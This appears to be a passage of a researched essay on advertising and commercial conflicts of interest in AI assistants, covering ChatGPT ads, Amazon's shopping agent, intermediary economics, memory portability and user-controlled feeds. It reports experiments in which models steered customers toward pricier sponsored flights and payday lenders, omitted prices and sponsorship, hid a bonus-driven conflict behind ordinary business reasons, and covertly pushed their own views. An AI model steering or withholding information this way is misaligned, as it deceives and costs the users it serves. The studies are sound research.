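This protects against the simplest kind of steering, in which a heater company pays for its heater to appear in the answer. That protection matters because models seem fairly easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator.

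But the ad and answer systems are separate only in how they run, and the same company sets the goals for both. OpenAI decides which abilities to improve, which follow-up questions ChatGPT asks and when it offers to compare products. Each of those decisions could bring in more ad revenue without any advertiser changing an answer. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by Fewer for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second customer with more money than the users, and that the developer will start shaping its users to suit advertisers.

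OpenAI's early results don't support that prediction. In March the company reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Still, steady trust is weak evidence on this point, because one would expect it whether the ads were harmless or did harm that users couldn't see.

OpenAI also argues that ads pay for free access. The computing needed to run ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and many of them would not or could not pay for it. Without ads, OpenAI might have to cut the free service or limit it to a weaker model. For someone who can't afford a subscription, an assistant with a labelled ad below its answers is probably much better than no assistant.

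So far, though, the ads earn little per user. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week. At that number of users, $1 billion a year in ad revenue is about 83 cents per user, and $100 billion a year would require about $83 per user.

Advertisers may not pay that much for ads in their present form. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as Google's search ads. One advertiser whose costs are known paid $1.72 per click, nearly twice what an average visit earned. This is only one account, and some advertisers report good results. OpenAI mentions an online shop whose sales came to three times its ad spending. But if many others find the ads unprofitable, OpenAI will have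 to charge less or make the ads more effective, for example by moving them closer to the answer.

### Who sees the ads

In October 2026 the American think tank Brookings published *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an article about who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. It discusses a large-scale analysis, apparently *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which the three researchers had published with Ro Encarnación in August. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how that study worked.

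The researchers ran a "sock puppet audit", in which they set up fake users and recorded what the service showed them. They used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. With 335 prompts, they generated more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. Retail and information companies placed roughly 57% of the ads.

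Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so each $1,000 lowered the odds of seeing an ad by about 2%. This effect compounds. If the pattern held over a difference of $50,000, the richer account's odds would be 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, of the poorer account's.

The audit can't show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted some groups, or the simulated users may have had different kinds of conversations. The researchers do not treat the pattern as evidence that OpenAI deliberately aims ads at poorer people. They found no statistically significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

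The income result complicates the argument about free access. People who can afford Plus avoid ads, and the poorer simulated accounts saw more of them than the richer ones. The people who may gain the most from a free assistant may also see the most ads around its answers.

The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text and usually promoted a company rather than a single product. The separation is outside evidence for OpenAI's account of the layout. It is harder to check whether the answers stay independent of the ads, because an answer could be biased even if the ad below it is clearly labelled.

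### When a shop runs the buyer's assistant

Amazon has an interest in which heater someone buys, even without an advertiser, because it sells heaters itself. In April 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that can buy products Amazon doesn't have from other shops' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 it combined these abilities in Alexa for Shopping, which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and purchases.

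Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon's agent as their main example of a conflict of interest. They accept that it offers users more choice and convenience. But Amazon gains by keeping people in its app, by collecting data on every transaction, including purchases from competitors, and potentially by steering customers towards companies that advertise with it. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect the recommendations.

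Amazon's incentive to favor its own products does not show that Alexa for Shopping gives worse advice. Amazon also has a reason to be helpful, since customers who keep ending up with bad heaters may shop elsewhere. Even so, self-preferencing would be harder to spot than a paid recommendation, because a heater company that pays for a place on a list leaves a contract and an invoice, while Amazon can move its own heater up the list without paying anyone.

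### Which providers have refused ads?

Google shows ads in some of its AI products but not in others. It brought them to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which surveyed the main providers' official documents as of May 2026, found that ads from Google's existing search and shopping campaigns could appear above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI Overview. ChatGPT's ads stay below the answer. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports that by November Google was also showing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, and that the ads in its AI answers were most common for clothing and electronics.

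That May survey listed no documented ads in the Gemini assistant. Google's leaders had twice denied plans for them around the turn of the year. Search Engine Journal reported that one of those leaders distinguished assistants from search because trust in an assistant is personal. That is a good reason to be cautious about putting ads in assistants, but having "no current plans" does little to rule them out later.

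Microsoft puts ads in its assistant, Copilot, and has tested an AI agent that chooses them. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes how the agent looks for commercial moments when an ad is unlikely to harm the user's experience, then finds and ranks candidate ads. In a 20-day live experiment, the agent raised a standard measure of ad revenue by 22% and ad coverage, roughly the share of opportunities that carry an ad, by 74%. Both figures measure success for Microsoft and its advertisers, not whether people got better help.

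The May survey found no official documentation of paid ads inside Meta's Llama assistant, xAI's Grok, Mistral's Le Chat or DeepSeek. These companies could still introduce ads, particularly Meta, which depends on advertising revenue from its social networks. Perplexity dropped ads altogether, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide to the market.

Anthropic has taken the clearest public stand by marketing its refusal to run ads, most visibly with a Super Bowl commercial that mocked the idea of ads in AI. The consultancy Forrester doubts that this will last. Its *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* argues that Anthropic could attract users with an ad-free product and reverse course later, much as Altman changed his mind. That is possible, but after mocking its rivals' ads, Anthropic would look worse than most companies if it introduced its own. A provider that refuses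 to run ads could also still take commissions, which could bias its advice more directly than a labelled ad under the answer.

### When does steering pay?

Economists studied biased intermediaries, such as financial advisers and comparison sites, long before AI assistants existed. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien, 2011) showed that an intermediary may deliberately send people to products they want less, accepting fewer visitors to earn more from each visit.

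Suppose heater A is worth $40 to the woman, after she has paid for it, and earns the provider nothing. Heater B is worth $32 to her and earns the provider $12. Recommending B costs her $8. She notices the loss with probability *p*. If she does, she uses the assistant less or leaves, and each dollar she lost costs the provider *w* dollars in future custom. The expected cost of steering her is therefore 8 × *w* × *p*, and the provider recommends B when

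12 > 8*wp*

If *w* is 3, the right-hand side is 24*p*, and the provider steers whenever *p* is below one half. If *w* is 6, it steers only when *p* is below a quarter. If *w* is less than 1.5, steering is profitable even when every user notices. *w* could be that low if a user has nowhere else to go, or if leaving would mean losing everything the assistant has learned about her.

The size of the payment also matters. If *w* were 3 and the provider earned $1.72 from heater B, the price Rijo reported for one click, the provider would steer only when *p* was below about 7%. So a commission on an expensive purchase should worry users more than a payment for a click.

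The provider is most tempted to steer the user when she would lose little. If B were worth $39 to her, and *w* were 3, the provider would risk only $3 to gain $12, so it would steer her every time. She would also be less likely to notice a loss of $1 than one of $8. Under this model, many slightly worse recommendations are therefore more likely than a few terrible ones.

The model can also represent OpenAI's argument about free access. The provider gains $12 and the woman loses $8, so she would be no worse off if at least $8 of the payment came back to her as a better free service. The model doesn't require the provider to pass it on. The money might also go to different people, since a user who never buys anything would enjoy the free service while heater buyers paid for it.

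Sellers also compete to influence the adviser, which the model leaves out. Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied this competition in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). If B's maker pays $12, A's maker may offer $13, and both may raise their prices to cover the cost. Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor found in *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019) that the harm depends on how the favoured seller makes its money. Bias leads the seller to offer customers a worse deal if it earns more by charging them more, but bias can leave customers better off if the seller earns more by serving them better, as a website might when good articles keep readers for longer. Heaters look more like the harmful case, at least on price.

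The model also considers only one user. She may never notice that she got the worse heater, but a journalist might discover that thousands of people did, and the provider could then lose far more than her business. Fines would add to that cost, as would any legal duty to act in her interest. The people who run the company may also refuse to mislead their users. On the other hand, she may blame the weather for her high electricity bill instead of the heater.

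The provider also doesn't have to choose between A and B. ChatGPT's design lets it recommend A in the answer and show an ad for B underneath, so the provider can earn money without giving bad advice. ChatGPT could also recommend neither and tell her to seal the windows, but the model doesn't include that option, and no heater company will pay for it.

News is the hardest thing to fit into the model because it has no price. A heater's running costs eventually show up on a bill, but if her briefing on the housing vote leaves out the drains, she may never find out that anything was missing, and *p* is then close to zero.

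## Do commercial interests change what assistants say, and do users notice?

Whether steering users is profitable depends partly on how often they notice it, which researchers have recently begun to measure. Their experiments bear on three claims that people often confuse. Strong evidence supports the first, that a company can instruct a model to steer users. There is much less evidence on whether the assistants people use today do this, and the evidence on whether steering leaves users worse off is mixed.

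### Models with a sponsor

The sponsored-flight experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026). Each of the 23 models acted as a booking assistant for a travel site. A hidden instruction named the airlines that paid the site a commission and encouraged the model to favour them, without ordering it to. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias toward one airline wouldn't distort the results.

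Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to customers whose details suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to poorer customers.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, and every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models raised the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and did not mention the sponsorship in 65%. Someone using an assistant like this could check every sentence it wrote and still miss these omissions.

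*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a response to the study on the travel blog View from the Wing, objected that the result seems to be "LLMs follow instructions", which is usually a good thing. The objection is fair for deployed assistants, since no airline had paid anyone and no real customer bought a ticket, but it is weaker as a defence of the models. The instruction was only a suggestion, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying, and some did so far more often than others. The blog also suggested that a richer customer might happily pay extra for a better airline, but the study drew sponsors at random, so the expensive airline was no better on average.

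The models also did not reliably follow instructions that favoured the customer. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but few did so completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly got worse, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A provider that writes "put the user first" into its hidden instructions would still have to test whether the model follows them.

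*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. These percentages are rough because another language model scored the replies. With a different scorer, the open-weight figure rose to 65% or 71% on the same replies.

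The replication also found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Unlike the provider in the earlier heater example, which weighed its payment against the business it might lose, the model recommended the expensive flight to customers who could afford it, almost regardless of what the site earned.

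Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models when the customer asked, in one sentence, for a neutral comparison table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the customer also told the model how to choose, and that instruction without the table cut the open-weight figure to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to drop its booking-site role and act as an independent adviser worked less well, leaving sponsored recommendations at 20%.

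So the woman would do well to ask for heaters ranked by yearly running cost, not just for "the best one". This only helps with the heaters the assistant has found, and there is no equivalent ranking for a news briefing.

An employer's interest can have a similar effect to a sponsor's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested the business advice models gave when the executive receiving it had a bonus at stake. In one trial, the chief executive's bonus required an operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. Cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 that quarter. The model noted all this in its written reasoning, along with a reminder to be objective. It then advised cancelling the programme because the lead chemist had left and margins were under pressure, so a reader of the advice would have seen ordinary business reasons. *Loyalty Capture* cautions that such reasoning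 doesn't prove the model recognised a conflict of interest and then suppressed it.

### Do people notice?

Wu and colleagues tested models without human customers. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 American e-book readers and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers made a random fifth of the displayed books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

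Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The right-hand column below shows the average share of a participant's guesses that were correct, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
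| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference to people's choices by itself. Most of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the others. The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they often attached caveats to the rivals. Those caveats predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did, but the study did not vary the tactics experimentally, so it can't establish which ones caused the choices.

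Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% of those who used the subtle one did. These figures are the closest thing to a measurement of *p*, the chance that a user notices in the earlier heater example. If *p* were 14.6%, recommending the worse heater would be profitable unless the provider lost more than about $10 in future business for each dollar the woman lost. The figure is only a rough guide, because noticing a sales pitch and losing money can each happen without the other.

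The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was too small to rule out chance, even though participants had also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. This matters more for ChatGPT's Sponsored Agents, which also combine a label with a conversational sales pitch, than for a labelled ad under an independent answer.

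An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put personalised ads inside a chatbot's replies. According to *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, an Inside Retail article by two of the researchers, half of the participants who received ads with a disclosure did not notice any advertising language. Many preferred the replies with ads and found them friendlier. But in a small survey of 48 people in April 2025, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Users who object to ads in principle may not object to one in a reply because they don't recognise it as an ad.

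A more direct disclosure may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared about 1,500 people who saw no label, a label saying that they were talking to an AI, or a statement that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, and 79.1% of the people who saw this statement remembered it. But 29.5% of the people who saw no label said they had seen an AI label, so every figure here that relies on what people remember noticing may be unreliable.

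### Are users worse off?

In the flight experiment, a customer who followed the sponsored advice would pay at least $500 more for a similar journey. Wu and colleagues also had a customer in financial trouble ask for advice, and encouraged the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans, when this was necessary for the customer's benefit. Every model they tested suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials, except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in at most 1%. But Claude 4.5 Opus had failed to mention the sponsorship in at least 95% of the cases where it brought up a sponsored flight, so good behaviour in one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee it in another.

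In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. This crude count included any reply that named such a lender or loan, even as a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated it very little. According to the paper, asking for a comparison table helps people who can shop around, and someone who needs money today may not be able to.

The book experiment gives less reason for alarm. Salvi and colleagues let everyone keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, but barely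 changed in the search group.

But this is weak evidence that steering is harmless. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others. A heater company with a poor product, by contrast, may have the most reason to pay for a recommendation. Most participants also preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, which suggests that they didn't much care which book they chose. They might have resisted the steering more if they had been spending a month's heating money.

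Ads can also make an answer worse without changing what anyone buys. *Ads that Talk Back* found that adding ads lowered a model's performance by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), a version of the researchers' article, reports a loss of 3% to 4% on many tasks. The loss is small, and many people would accept it to get a free assistant.

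These experiments show that some kinds of steering would cost people money if they followed the advice, but none measured what real customers of a deployed assistant lost.

### What deployed assistants do

The experiments with sponsors also provide no evidence that any provider has sold a place in its assistant's answers, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The audit of ChatGPT's ads described earlier wasn't designed to detect a change in the answers.

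The clearest known case of a deployed assistant pushing a message came in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed quickly because the claims had no connection to their questions. That case did not involve advertising, and a paid heater recommendation would be harder to notice in an answer about heaters.

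Researchers have looked more closely at whether models favour their own makers, which is easier to test from outside because it needs no invented sponsor. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI models for coding, mathematics and other work, then compared the rankings with the models' scores on performance tests. All three companies' models placed their own company's products about 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, or roughly one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias. The effect is small, and test scores don't capture everything that makes a model useful.

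Other results are mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, its preference switched to the company associated with that identity. A provider might therefore create some favouritism unintentionally by telling the model whose assistant it is. But word associations are very different from product advice. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether tagging different companies in a post changed models' estimates of how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

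There is even less evidence about ordinary products. An early test in *LLM Whisperer* (2024) covered browsers, phones, email and virtual-reality headsets as well as language models. Meta's Llama models recommended a Google language model at least 7.84% of the time, while Google's own model did so 2.56% of the time. Llama models also recommended Meta's headsets less often than the Google and OpenAI models did. Those models are now old, and the test did not include a shop's own assistant. It is still unknown whether Alexa for Shopping moves Amazon's heaters up the list.

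Repeated recommendations of the same heater would not prove that the assistant's provider was paid or that the assistant favours the provider's own goods. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favour well-known brands when no sponsor is involved. A lesser-known brand could overcome this by using authoritative language, including invented clinical evidence. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by AI. The models preferred GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people preferred them 36% of the time. The analysis did not detect any extra preference among the models for their own writing. The paper's author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this.

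Models may also steer people towards opinions no one has paid for. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models on questions without a correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake, after telling them which way the user was leaning. It reported that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. To show that money had changed an answer, an auditor would therefore need to compare the same assistant with and without the commercial interest, which usually only the provider can do.

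### Slow persuasion and missing news

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing how a provider might influence opinion in everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

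The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Measured as a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The margin of error on the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert effect on that measure could be zero.

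One reason is that people seldom gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic at least once. After five weeks only a third had, so they added economic news and suggested conversation topics to every group's assistant. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered basic income, and it had come up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The other reason is that brief mentions didn't persuade people much. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most chances to mention it received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

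Some users also sensed that something was wrong. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the assistant 0.12 points more biased and was 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as other users trusted the unmodified assistant, and sent about as many messages. A provider would have risked losing some future business to gain very little influence.

This is reassuring about an assistant that slips arguments into unrelated conversations, but less so about the woman's briefing on the housing vote. The assistant in the experiment had to wait for an opening, whereas she raises the vote herself, so her assistant could leave out the drains every time she asks. The experiment's users could also see the added arguments, but she would see only a normal-looking summary.

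Velez and colleagues did not vary the news people received. When they added a lead story on economics to the assistant's daily digest, they gave it to all three groups. They acknowledge that an assistant drawing on biased sources might have a larger effect. *Polarization by Default* (Barrie, Bail and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to map biases in how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose content, but a simulation can't show how those choices affect readers over eight weeks.

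A smaller test within the Velez study is more relevant to a one-sided briefing. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It gave some participants a more positive account and others a balanced account of the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. The test doesn't isolate the effect of omission, because the assistant could also add favourable arguments. But it suggests that a slanted answer has more influence when the user has asked about the subject.

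Omission might also have less effect than that. The woman may hear about the drains from a neighbour or a campaign leaflet, and one missing fact may not change her vote. But measuring only her opinion could miss the harm. If her briefing leaves out the drains, she might vote the same way she would have otherwise, yet be unprepared when her street floods.

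## Would competition give users filters they control?

If the woman's briefing left out the drains, she could switch to an assistant that reported them. Supporters of middleware relied on that kind of choice to keep filter companies honest. In their design, a filter company would have little to sell except its judgement, so it would lose users to a rival if it betrayed them. Nobody would have to decide what a good filter is for everyone, and the state would only have to keep the market open.

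In one respect this argument is stronger for assistants than it was for social media. Someone who leaves Facebook leaves her friends behind, but an assistant works just as well if nobody she knows uses it. She can also try a second assistant without giving up the first.

But competition protects a user only if she can tell that her filter is bad, can leave it without losing much, and cares enough about control to exercise it.

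### Noticing a bad filter

A reader usually can't notice that a fact is missing from a briefing unless she already knows it. People often miss bias even when the evidence is in front of them. In the book-buying experiment, fewer than a quarter of those who talked to an openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

The easiest check is to ask two assistants the same question. Suppose one gives the woman 8 points about the housing plan and the other gives 10, with 4 in common. She now has 14 different points, and if only the second assistant mentioned the drains, she can see that the first left them out.

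She can also roughly estimate how many points both assistants missed, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. For the housing plan, that gives 8 × 10 ÷ 4, or 20 points. The two answers contain 14 different points between them, so about 6 are probably missing from both.

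The method assumes that the two assistants choose their points independently, and they probably don't. If the local newspaper blocks both companies' crawlers, neither assistant will report what only that newspaper has published. Shared sources also make the answers overlap more. If they have 8 points in common, the estimate falls to 8 × 10 ÷ 8, or 10, which is the number of points she already has. She would conclude that nothing was missing, even though neither assistant mentioned the drains.

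She can therefore learn more from disagreement between assistants than from agreement, though she can't learn its cause. For example, the BBC's choice to stay out of ChatGPT could look like the provider's bias.

A user may not have to do the checking herself. Many markets work tolerably well for careless buyers because a few careful ones punish bad sellers, and a newspaper or consumer group could compare assistants for everybody. This works best when everybody gets the same product, since an inspector who tests one jar of jam learns about the rest of the batch. But assistants adapt their answers to the person asking, as the models in the flight experiment did with richer and poorer customers. A tester with a new account might get better advice than someone who has used her assistant for two years, even if nobody at the company intended it.

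### What a user leaves behind

Kapoor and colleagues expected memory to tie people to their assistants, because an agent that has learned about someone over several years can serve her far better than a new one can. ChatGPT's memory has improved a good deal since then. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, accurate recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and success at following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These improvements benefit people who stay with ChatGPT, but they also increase what users lose by switching.

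An example shows why the cost of leaving matters so much. Suppose moving to another assistant would cost the woman the equivalent of $50, in time and in worse answers while the new one gets to know her. If her present assistant makes her lose $8 on each of four purchases a year, or $32 in total, the move pays for itself after about 19 months. If she loses only $1 on each purchase, the move takes more than 12 years to pay off, and she would be sensible to put up with the loss. If moving cost her $5, it would pay off in about two months in the first case and 15 months in the second.

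This assumes that she knows what she is losing and that the new assistant wouldn't steer her at all. Still, it suggests that making it easier to switch assistants would do most to prevent the small, steady steering that providers have the strongest reason to try.

Some providers have started to make switching easier. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* is aimed at people who have "spent months teaching another AI" how they work. The user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into her old assistant, which lists everything it remembers about her, and she then pastes that list into Claude. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the import works on free and paid plans, and she can also ask Claude to write out its memories of her word for word so that she can move them to another assistant.

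Google followed in March 2026, announcing in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) that Gemini would accept a pasted list of memories and a file containing a person's whole chat history. The file can be up to 5 gigabytes, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download one from ChatGPT or Claude. By the end of October, Meta was accepting chat files too, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

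With the copy-and-paste method, the old assistant writes the list, so the user has to rely on the company she is leaving for a full account of what it knows about her. Anthropic's prompt tells the old assistant not to summarise or omit anything, and to confirm at the end that the list is complete, but that confirmation isn't much of a check. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises people to put ChatGPT in its slower Thinking mode first, because it then produces a more thorough summary. How much information the user keeps therefore depends on how thorough the old assistant's list is, despite the article's title.

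She would also have trouble spotting gaps in the list. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. ChatGPT had created most of them without being asked, and they often contained psychological or personal details. A user who never knew that her assistant had noted her anxiety about money won't notice if that note isn't transferred, even though it may have shaped the advice she was getting.

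More information can be lost during import. Anthropic calls its imports experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep personal details unrelated to work. It might not keep the detail about the woman's cold rented flat, although she could add it again by hand.

Moving the whole chat history avoids relying on a selective summary, but it gives the new provider far more than the user may want it to have. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, which includes training its models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that addresses part of this problem. As Tech and Social Cohesion describes it, the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and uses keywords to flag conversations about subjects such as health and money. The user then decides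 what to keep, remove or black out. The tool currently requires installing the programming language Python, so few people who just want to change chatbots will use it. The Center calls it a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is a non-profit that works with technology companies on moving personal data. Its *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) welcomes the memory transfers but points out that European data protection law also requires companies to send a person's data directly to another service, which they rarely do. Google launched Gemini's import tool everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In September, DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) still called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete".

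DTI has also written a shared format for conversation histories. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* says this format would let people switch services without losing what they have built up. That seems too optimistic. A shared format makes transcripts easier to move, but the conclusions an assistant has drawn from them may be worth more to the user, and each provider stores those conclusions differently. A new assistant could draw its own conclusions from the old chats, which might be better or worse.

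### Accounts, phones and browsers

Besides chats, ChatGPT's memory can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI. Gemini can use a person's Gmail, photos and search history if she allows it. Sanglaji gives the example of Gemini planning a trip to Barcelona around the neighbourhood of the traveller's chosen hotel.

Connecting Gmail to a different assistant probably takes a few minutes, so it is a smaller obstacle than memory. But Google owns the mail, photo and search services, and has considerable control over how well outside assistants can use them. A person who keeps most of her life in Google's services might get better answers from Gemini even if a rival had the better model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that companies could go further and design their services to work best with their own agents.

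Google also makes the Android operating system and the Chrome browser, so it can put its assistant in front of people before they think about choosing one. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's search monopoly case against Google, barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. He still let it pay phone makers and browser companies for placement. The order should help rivals, at least those that can also afford to pay, get onto other companies' phones, but it does less about Google's own products.

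DTI notes that the Open Markets Institute and others have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots and virtual assistants under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms.

Users can still install a different assistant in a minute, but most people have no particular reason to. The assistant that came with the phone answers their questions, and they can't see what it leaves out.

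### Do people want to set their own filters?

Social media companies have offered users some control for years, but most of it goes unused. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on how algorithms affect people's sense of who they are, Brown (2026) quotes an earlier finding by Jonathan Stray and others that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with" such controls. This seems to count against a theory that depends on people choosing their filters, but Brown points out that the finding is about existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind, and may not hold for middleware or for a filter that people can talk to.

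People may also ignore the buttons because the buttons don't do much. One Bluesky user told researchers he had muted 30 keywords to keep politics out of his feed but still saw political posts. Another had given up telling Twitter to show him less of something, because he never saw less of it.

Both were taking part in the most useful study of what happens when people can describe the feed they want. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, built at Princeton, that creates a Bluesky feed from a request in plain English. Someone might ask for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club but nothing distressing or political, an example from the Princeton article *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026).

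A language model first turns the description into a list of suggested accounts, hashtags and searches, along with rules about what to include and what to limit. The user can edit all of these. The system then collects posts from those sources, a model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the rules, and the system removes posts that score zero. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in ordering the rest. The user can therefore set, inspect and change nearly every step of the filter, which is more than any large platform allows.

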